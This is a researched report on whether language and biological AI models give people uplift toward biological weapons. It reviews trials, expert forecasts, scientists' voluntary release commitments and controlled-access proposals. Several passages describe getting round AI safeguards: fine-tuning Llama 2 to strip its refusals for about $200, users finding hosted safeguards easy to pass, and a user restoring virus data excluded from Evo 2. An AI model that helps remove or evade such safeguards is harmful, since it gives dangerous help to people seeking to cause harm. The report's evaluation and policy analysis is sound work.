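Researchers recruit people with the level of skill that worries them, such as novices with no laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and researchers could mistake the effect of their motivation for the effect of the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model.

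How much a model helps depends on how well people do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 people complete a task with a model. If 25 out of 100 complete it with a search engine, the model has added five successes, but if nobody does, it has added all 30. A study that tests only people with a model can't distinguish these cases, so it can't measure marginal risk.

The choice of task matters almost as much. Having people answer questions or write a plan for experts to grade is fairly cheap, but a plan that looks good may fail in practice. Laboratory trials take weeks and cost far more, and researchers have to use harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous.

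### The dispute over an early test of Llama 2

The argument about open models and biological weapons began with a study that had no such comparison group. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be terrorists seeking the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The participants had to state this aim openly.

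They put their questions to two copies of the model, the ordinary version and one fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The fine-tuning cost about $200, whereas training the original had cost Meta roughly $5 million in computing. The ordinary copy almost always refused, and the altered copy nearly always tried to help.

No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, although one came close. The altered model often invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. All but one still found it much more helpful than the ordinary version.

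Gopal and colleagues concluded that people can easily remove safeguards once a developer publishes a model's weights, and that more capable models would then help malicious people cause pandemics. Their study demonstrated that safeguards are easy to remove, but it gave much weaker support to the claim about pandemics because it had no comparison group that used only a search engine.

One critic focused on this in a long forum post, *Propaganda or Science*, which examined the evidence that policy papers cited against open models. The critic wanted evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops them from making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics, and biology might have a similar obstacle. The critic also noted that the researchers had marked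 the participants' work against a checklist drawn from public sources, so experts at least could find the information online.

Gopal and colleagues had already replied to this in their paper. They argued that even if the information is available elsewhere, a model explains it to non-experts, saves them from searching many pages and helps them judge whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". The critic answered that someone could have said the same about Google when it was new, and few people would have banned search engines on that basis.

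The reply is plausible, but it makes the lack of a group using a search engine more important. If the danger lies in convenience, the researchers needed to show how much time or effort the model saved, and they could have done so by comparison with such a group. In the personal post *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of some of the researchers at SecureBio, liked much of the paper but thought the researchers had not decided what they were trying to communicate.

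The researchers revised the paper within days. They had given the altered model extra training on published virology papers, and critics objected that any dangerous knowledge might have come from those papers. The new version stated that this training had not noticeably improved the model. One critic complained that the researchers reported no experiment to support this.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different models. Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, and warned about later ones. In a comment on the critic's post, one supporter of open source called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument in the long run, because AI was becoming useful for almost everything. The commenter thought a better test was whether AI helps more with weapons than with other work.

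### The null results of 2024

RAND and OpenAI soon ran studies with the missing comparison. RAND assigned 15 small teams, 45 people in all, to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then graded how workable the plans were. The difference between the two groups' grades could easily have been due to chance.

OpenAI's study was larger, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave its participants a research version of the model with weaker restrictions. RAND's teams used ordinary versions and struggled with refusals, so their result is weaker evidence of how much an open model could help them.

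*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this evidence and concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk. It identified four published studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. Two were the RAND and OpenAI studies. Another did not compare the models with the internet. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants or show whether the effect was significant. The same contractor had worked on three of the four studies.

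Peppin and colleagues objected more broadly that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs. The attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work and release the result effectively. They knew of no experiment that linked better information from a language model to success at any of these later steps. They recommended that researchers study the whole process, and that policymakers pay more attention to models built for biology than to general chatbots.

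They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people in the world have the relevant skills and materials, and treat that number as evidence of a formidable barrier. Gopal's team cites a similar estimate, of researchers with the skills to assemble an influenza virus, as a sign of how accessible the technology has become. Whether 30,000 is few or many depends on how likely any of those people are to want to cause harm, which an uplift study cannot measure.

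The review fairly described a limited body of research, and its call for better experiments was justified. But small trials that find no significant effect do not show that the effect is zero, and the models they tested were already old. Several of the reviewers worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, although others came from universities and independent institutes.

### A trial in a real laboratory

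*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

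The researchers gave all 153 participants goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' usual safety classifiers were off, so the test was closer to using an unrestricted model than an ordinary hosted service. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

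The researchers' main preregistered measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, as did five without. The table shows this result and the results for one core task, growing human cells.

| Measure | With models | Internet alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
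| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a value above 1 means that people with models did better. For the core tasks, the ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are roughly consistent with anything between models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.18.

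The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The interval also includes effects large enough to matter. If the true ratio were 2.62, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a gain of 10 points when estimating how much AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf attack. That estimate concerned science graduates and a different task, so the two gains are only roughly comparable, but this trial alone does not rule out an effect of that size.

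Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The cell-growing result narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants. It was significant among regular attenders, but that comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to attend after joining a group. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with AI models was ahead on 21 of them, so the models seemed to help people get started and progress further even when they did not finish. Combining all five tasks in one statistical model gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is tentative.

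The participants' accounts help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people given models thought less of them by the end than in the second week. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little basis for spotting the mistakes. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

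The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks. A low success rate under these conditions is somewhat reassuring about novices, whichever group they were in.

### Much larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

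The study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without models. A few found some of the published questions online. The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, so comparing the novices with them may overstate how well the novices did. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

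The two trials used models of the same generation, so newer technology cannot explain the contrast either. The main difference is what participants had to produce. The computer tasks required only an answer, which a model can write itself. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy.

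The internet was also a better alternative to a model for laboratory work than for the computer problems. Videos demonstrate common laboratory techniques well, and people without a model could learn from them. Some of the computer problems required rare specialist knowledge that a novice would struggle to find or understand through a search engine, so a model could help more.

Large gains in answering questions can therefore come with little or no gain in completing laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review which covers both trials, suggests that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work. This difference may shrink as more laboratory work is automated, because a person could then delegate some of the steps that require manual skill.

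The participants in Zhang's study used hosted models, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses. If the safeguards on hosted models were that easy to pass in 2025, removing them may not have given these users much more help.

### People who already know some biology

Although there are many novices, models may give more help to people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training can ask more precise questions than a novice and judge the answers better. Specialists might use a model to work outside their own field or to work faster.

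The limited evidence on experts mostly comes from AI companies' system cards. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of 33 people for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists at a similar level averaged 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% without one. That difference was statistically significant, though flaws kept even the best plans from being fully workable.

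These were written plans, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about such scores, but it tested beginners, who often failed at practical work that a trained biologist already knows how to do. A model that does little for novices could still help some experts a good deal, if novices are limited by practical skill and those experts by specialised knowledge. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared experts with and without models.

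SecureBio reached a similar view without a trial. In April 2026, three of its specialists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical detail. The specialists thought this probably made it less useful to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research directions and design tools. A version without refusals could be more useful to both groups.

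### Newer trials of attack planning

The largest recent study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 non-experts. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

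The biology part had three groups. One group of 45 planned without a model and later revised their plans with one. Another 45 worked only without a model, and 49 used a model from the start. The researchers decided in advance that "material uplift" would mean the model improved a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting afresh and for people revising.

Of the plans for four kinds of weapon, including biological weapons, only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards and tested it again before wider release. Expert graders judged that 19% of the biological plans made with the model reflected instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but they evidently did not think that good instruction made the plans much more likely to work.

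Requiring the model to help with both starting and revising a plan guards against false alarms, but it could also miss a real danger. An attacker needs help only once, yet a model that was very useful for starting a plan but not for revising one would fail the test for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues found that, for at least one kind of weapon, the two effects went in opposite directions.

The most recent trial appears in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. It compared ten novices who used Beam with ten who used Kimi K3, both open-weight models. None of the novices had a scientific education, and each had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a historical virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

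Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial can't show this directly, because it had no group that used the internet alone. It tested only whether Beam added to the risk from an open model that people could already download. Beam's users did worse on average, but 20 participants were too few to settle the question.

One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is sensible when comparing averages. But the danger might come from a single capable person, so this unusual result is the one to investigate. It could reflect hidden knowledge, a lucky set of questions or an ability of the model that most novices failed to draw out. A larger trial could distinguish between these explanations.

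### What experts forecast

No trial measures how likely an epidemic is, so *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* relies on people's estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

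| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's results would then imply a yearly risk of about 1.5%. But the experts had a later date in mind when they made that estimate, and might have answered differently had they known how soon a model would pass the test.

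The two middle rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. An AI that really enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza should be more alarming than one that did well on a test, yet the median estimate for it was slightly lower. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities. People may also be unable to judge such small probabilities precisely enough for the difference to be meaningful.

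Keeping models proprietary was one of the safeguards assumed in the 0.4% figure. The institute's short summary mentions only measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers, but the fuller description adds a requirement that leading models have closed weights. The experts thought these measures together would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

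The survey gives some support to restricting open weights, but it does not show how much the restriction would achieve alone. It paired closed weights with protection against jailbreaking, which makes sense because either would be weak without the other. Screening might account for much of the benefit, and it would also work against users of open models.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They expected the chance of an outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. They evidently regard a lack of laboratory skill as an important obstacle, but not the only one. The generalists had predicted the trial's outcome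 better than the specialists, which is a reason to treat the specialists' other forecasts with some caution.

### What the trials leave out about open weights

Apart from the studies of Llama 2 and Beam, these trials mostly tested hosted models, but their results can still apply to open ones. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss further in August 2025, the model's biological test scores roughly matched those of o3, which was used in both the laboratory and computer trials. Participants in the laboratory trial also used models without the usual safety classifiers. The laboratory trial is therefore a rough guide to what people could have done with the best open models of late 2025.

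Evidence from older models is a poorer guide to current ones. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open-weight models in its comparison scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% is better than the median expert's.

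The laboratory trial showed that scores like these can greatly overstate the help novices get, so they are no substitute for repeating the trial with new models. A repeat would need more participants or easier tasks, because too few successes would again produce a wide interval. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

No trial has compared misuse under open and closed release. Researchers could test this by giving one group the internet alone, another a hosted model with its normal safeguards, and a third the same model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the second and third groups would estimate what open weights add. Gopal's team came closest, but each participant used both copies of Llama 2 together, so the study could not separate their effects. Reflection describes no attempt to remove either model's refusals.

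Even this trial would miss some of the protection that hosting offers. Anthropic found suspicious biological work by monitoring users for weeks and then closed their accounts, which a short experiment could not easily reproduce. The result would also depend on the host. SecureBio found that some hosted models refuse far more dangerous prompts than others, so removing the safeguards would probably make a much bigger difference for users of the strictest models.

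## Whether scientists' voluntary commitments change what is released

Universities produce most biological AI models, and Hanke and colleagues noted in June 2026 that no binding rules require developers to reduce the risk of misuse. Scientists' expectations of each other therefore largely determine whether a hazardous model is released online. In 2024 many leading protein designers promised to assess their models and to limit the release of any with serious unresolved risks. Researchers have since found few biological models with documented checks. In the clearest case of scientists changing a release decision, they pushed a company towards more openness.

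### How community norms should work

Researchers in a field agree on what counts as responsible behaviour and put their names to it. Colleagues then notice when someone falls short, and a scientist who ignores the norms may lose collaborators or reputation. Students learn the norms during their training. The Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023), which describes the meeting behind the 2024 commitments, expresses the hope that voluntary guidelines will set community standards and encourage ethical behaviour.

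Funders and journals can give the norms more force because scientists need money and publications. Organisations that join NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) pledge to review biosecurity before awarding a grant and to check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that some funders already ask applicants how they will limit misuse.

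These pressures are still weak for AI models. Hanke and colleagues found that NTI's recent guidance on reviewing grants did not yet cover work done entirely on computers. Many developers publish biological models without peer review, so journal editors have no chance to ask about risk. Developers also have academic and commercial incentives to publish quickly.

### Two precedents from laboratory biology

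In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that engineered microbes might escape. A group of them asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) recounts that the statement from the 1975 Asilomar conference became the blueprint for guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. The NIH paid for much of the research, so scientists who wanted its money had to follow its guidelines. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a scientific community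 can write sensible rules, but weaker evidence that scientists will follow them when no funder requires it.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting restricted how scientists did experiments, not what they published. It also left out biological weapons, which many people thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme.

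The dispute over H5N1 bird flu concerned publication. By 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without key details. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

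The pause delayed further experiments but did not keep the results secret. Experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication, the American board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both journals published in 2012. The American government imposed a more lasting restraint that year by telling its agencies to review the dual-use research they funded.

In both cases the scientists needed specialised laboratories and usually public money, which gave institutions a way to enforce the rules. But a small team can train many biological models on public data with modest computing power and publish them online in an afternoon.

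### The 2024 protein-design commitments

The Institute for Protein Design held its summit in October 2023. Its head of communications, Ian Haydon, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 meeting was "our explicit model". The resulting statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), appeared the following March and contains ten voluntary commitments. Among other things, signers promise to:

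- avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm;
- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and help to improve screening;
- keep evaluating their own software, and seek to reduce every meaningful risk they find;
- review risks together at regular, secure meetings;
- report concerning research, and communicate the benefits and risks of their own.

The statement suggests ways to carry out each promise. For software, these include testing a model before release and limiting the release if a meaningful risk remains.

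Only researchers who actively develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules could sign, although anyone could join a separate list of supporters. More than 100 had signed by the launch, and 186 by April 2025. The signers include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, as well as Horvitz and Wittmann, who found the gap in DNA screening. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not bind their universities or companies. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, but two had joined by April 2025.

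Nobody checks whether signers keep their commitments. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce them, and the statement lets each signer act on them "in ways that are appropriate for them". It does not define a meaningful risk or specify who should decide whether one remains. A signer could neglect most of the commitments without anyone noticing. The one about buying DNA is the easiest to verify, because an outsider can find out whether a supplier screens its orders.

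The signers also affirmed openness as the starting point for release decisions and warned against overstating risks as an excuse to limit open science. A signer who publishes a model's weights after finding no serious risk has kept the commitment, so the number of open models is weak evidence of whether signers are complying.

*Responsible Biodesign Workshop* recommends actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders, based on a follow-up meeting in January 2025. Hanke and colleagues report that members of the same initiative have also called for a joint effort to develop reviews of risky tools, both before and after the tools are built. So the signers had promised to evaluate their models before the field had a standard way to do it.

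Outsiders have made the promises slightly easier to check. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* collects what developers of biological tools say they have done about misuse, such as consulting experts or testing for dangerous abilities. Readers can use it to compare developers, but it covers only what those developers chose to disclose.

### The return to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 scientists and policy specialists met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Participants spent about three months writing, revising and endorsing 27 separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than one joint statement. According to Rice University, an entreaty needed the support of only 10% of attendees, so most participants need not have agreed with any particular one.

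The entreaty on AI had wider support. More than 100 researchers endorsed it, according to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The entreaty proposed building safeguards into new tools, improving DNA screening to recognise AI designs, keeping confidential records of DNA orders, and setting levels of access modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Some of its supporters and other researchers later developed those access levels into a system of tiers for biological data. A different entreaty condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out.

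One of the AI working groups discussed how, within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had restored the virus data that its makers had excluded. According to Rice University's account, the lesson is that safety by design will fail without shared, enforceable norms. That reading is reasonable, but the entreaties are not enforceable either. For them to work as the 1975 statement did, a funder or government would have to make them conditions that scientists must meet.

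### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

The best evidence on what developers do comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. In 2026 it surveyed biology-related models released since September 2024, which was about six months after the protein designers made their commitments. Its researchers found roughly 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases, then used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest, such as each model's training data and safeguards.

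This left 1,196 models, including tools for designing proteins and drugs, tools for predicting the properties of pathogens, and the leading general language models. Epoch AI reviewed 72 notable models by hand, along with every model that appeared to have a safeguard. The counts in this table are approximate because they come from Epoch AI's published percentages.

| Documented practice | Share of all models | Leading language models | Other models |
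|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 18 | 12 |
| Test for a risky ability before release | 2.3% | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 21 | 17 |

About 38 models had safeguards, and more than half of these were leading language models. Of all the leading language models, 95% had a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of other models. Most of the 17 or so protected biological models used safety techniques after training, and about six had filtered their training data. Only about one checked requests or outputs during use, which is the usual method for hosted chatbots.

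An earlier survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards on 3%. The new figure is 1.4%, so there is no sign of improvement, although the two surveys may have covered different kinds of tools.

These low figures do not prove that scientists broke their commitments. Hanke and colleagues think that most biological models pose no substantial risk, and a tool that predicts how well a drug will dissolve probably needs no safeguard. The share of models with worrying abilities that had safeguards would be more useful to know. If the 17 models with safeguards were the only ones that posed a serious risk, 1.4% would be an excellent result. Nothing suggests that developers identified the risky models so accurately, but the overall percentage cannot rule it out.

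Epoch AI could also count only what developers had documented. A laboratory might discuss a model's risks, find none and leave the discussion out of its paper. The method may have missed some documented safeguards too. Epoch AI's researchers checked by hand each model for which the AI reported a safeguard, but relied on the AI alone for most of the others. They were therefore more likely to catch a safeguard the AI had wrongly reported than one it had missed.

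Epoch AI also did not test whether the safeguards work, so its count includes the filtering of training data, even though users of an open-weight model may be able to restore what was removed.

A voluntary norm could have a wide effect even if it persuaded only a handful of teams, provided they make the models that others build on. About one in five of the models were fine-tuned versions of an existing one, and 58 of them were built on one family of protein models, ESM-2. If the makers of these base models leave out hazardous data, many later models will start without it, although someone could add it back.

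### Whether signing made a difference

Epoch AI did not compare people who signed the 2024 commitments with people who did not. Many of the models in its survey are unrelated to protein design, and their developers may never have considered signing.

*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey of the protein-design community. It covered about 54 researchers connected with Rosetta Commons, most of them questioned at a conference in November 2024. Some respondents described checking individual proteins they had designed, for example for toxicity, but none gave an example of assessing an AI model for risk. That is a poor result eight months after the commitments, though many of the respondents may have been users of these models rather than developers.

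Curtis and colleagues did know of four models whose makers had examined the risks:

- **Evo**, the predecessor of Evo 2. The Arc Institute left certain viruses out of its training data and consulted outside experts.
- **AlphaFold 3.** Google DeepMind assessed its risks and benefits and interviewed specialists in fields such as virology and national security.
- **ESM3.** The company EvolutionaryScale published a version trained on filtered data, kept the unfiltered version private and compared how well they performed.
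- **Protein Set Transformer**, a model for studying viruses. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect people and other mammals, and asked independent experts to consider its effects.

None of the developers appears to have decided beforehand what result would lead them to restrict the model. Without such a threshold, a team that has spent a year on a model can easily conclude that whatever it finds is acceptable.

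The four cases do not show that signing changed anyone's behaviour. Scientists from the Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale signed the commitments, but Google DeepMind's researchers did not sign at first, and Protein Set Transformer had no signatories among its authors in April 2025. The Arc Institute had already excluded the viruses when it presented Evo in February 2024, shortly before the commitments came out. Developers who are already careful may be more willing to sign.

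Researchers could test whether the commitments change what is released by comparing signers' models from before and after March 2024 with similar models by people who did not sign. Much of the material already exists. Epoch AI has removed the details of safeguards from its public database but offers them to researchers with a legitimate interest. The comparison should cover only models with potentially dangerous abilities, because including harmless ones would hide any effect.

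Even if signers proved more careful, that would not show they had prevented any misuse. Neither survey tracks misuse, and no published study appears to have measured whether voluntary commitments reduce it.

### The protest over AlphaFold 3

Scientists can also press a developer to release more. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without publishing the model's code or weights. Other scientists could use it only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day, banned commercial use and did not accept newly invented drug molecules. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that others would need months to turn into working software.

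Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues sent *Nature* an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that nobody could properly check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims or build on the work, and that *Nature* had failed to enforce its own policy on sharing code. One of them had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without success. After more than 500 people had signed, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

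Biosecurity does not seem to have been the main reason for the restrictions on AlphaFold3, so easing them was probably not a victory of openness over biosecurity. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity was one of many factors in the journal's decisions about code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). But John Jumper, one of the model's senior developers, said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. According to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein-Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, the company originally restricted the model to balance research access with its commercial interests.

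AlphaFold 3's developers kept their promise in November 2024, but only partly opened the model. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that academic scientists had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights.

Researchers at MIT went further and released Boltz-1, an equivalent model that anyone can use, including companies, as Ouyang reports. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes how five drug companies joined forces to train OpenFold3, another open equivalent, on their private data even before the model's official release. Google DeepMind vets the people who ask for its weights and had blocked a small number of viral proteins on its website, but neither control applies to models that other people run.

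At least 20 people signed both the open letter and the 2024 commitments. The two positions are consistent, because the commitments favour openness unless a model has serious unresolved risks, and the developers had reported none.

Unlike a promise to be careful, the protest had a specific demand, a public target and a journal with a written policy, and many of those who signed wanted to use the model themselves. When a colleague skips a risk assessment, other scientists usually can't tell and have little to gain by complaining. Community pressure may therefore work better against secrecy than against careless release, although one dispute doesn't establish a pattern.

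Distrust makes restraint even harder. Most respondents to the survey by Curtis and colleagues doubted the safety reasons developers had given for limiting access to protein-design tools. Google DeepMind had earlier withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations, to prevent unsafe uses, and some scientists suspected it had other reasons too. A developer with a genuine concern may therefore struggle to convince colleagues. Publishing the reasoning behind a restriction, without the dangerous details, would let them judge that reasoning rather than the company's motives.

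### Who counts as the community

Most signatories of the 2024 commitments are senior scientists who lead research teams. Students and junior researchers, who often write the software and decide what to put online, could sign only if they counted as active developers, and the organisers mainly sought senior scientists. The signatories also come from only part of the world. Epoch AI found that the United States and China together produce most biological models, but only six of the 186 signatories in April 2025 gave an affiliation in China, and none gave one in India or Africa.

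A norm that a small group sets can still spread if others respect its members. But people who never agreed to it have less reason to follow it, and any one of them could publish a model.

Later meetings drew on a wider range of experts without necessarily giving them a vote. More than 100 people from universities, governments, civil society and AI companies met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference's secretariat adopted the final principles based on those discussions, according to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

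The public has had a smaller part, although a pandemic would affect even people who had never used an AI model. The 2024 signers promised to inform the public and engage people with diverse perspectives, but did not set up a way for the public to influence a release. *Getting democracy wrong*, which examines earlier AI principles drawn up at Asilomar, argues that this style of self-regulation restricts public engagement and strengthens industry's control.

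The 1975 meeting was open to observers. About 15% of the participants came from the media, Paul Berg, one of its organisers, recalled in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Many scientists had feared that public debate would hold back their research, but Berg thought it had encouraged responsible discussion. This is one organiser's recollection, and the journalists' presence did not in itself give them a say in the decisions.

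Members of the public could say how much risk they would accept for faster medical research, and they wouldn't need to learn any dangerous details to do so. The Arc Institute's researchers consulted specialists about Evo and then proposed collecting feedback from people the model might affect. Developers could collect this feedback before they publish a model's weights, while it could still change their decision.

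## Controlled access and review: who decides, and on what advice

Several groups have proposed ways to share hazardous biological data and models with some people but not everyone. Their proposals apply at different stages: when scientists collect data, before they train a model, when they release it, and while people use it. Very little of this is law yet.

### Restricting a small share of new data

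*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from a dataset. The name is similar to laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | Nothing |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
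| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses likely to cause pandemics among animals | A verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Spread, severity and immune escape, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would bring their own code, and results could leave only after someone had checked them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

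Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Policymakers would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

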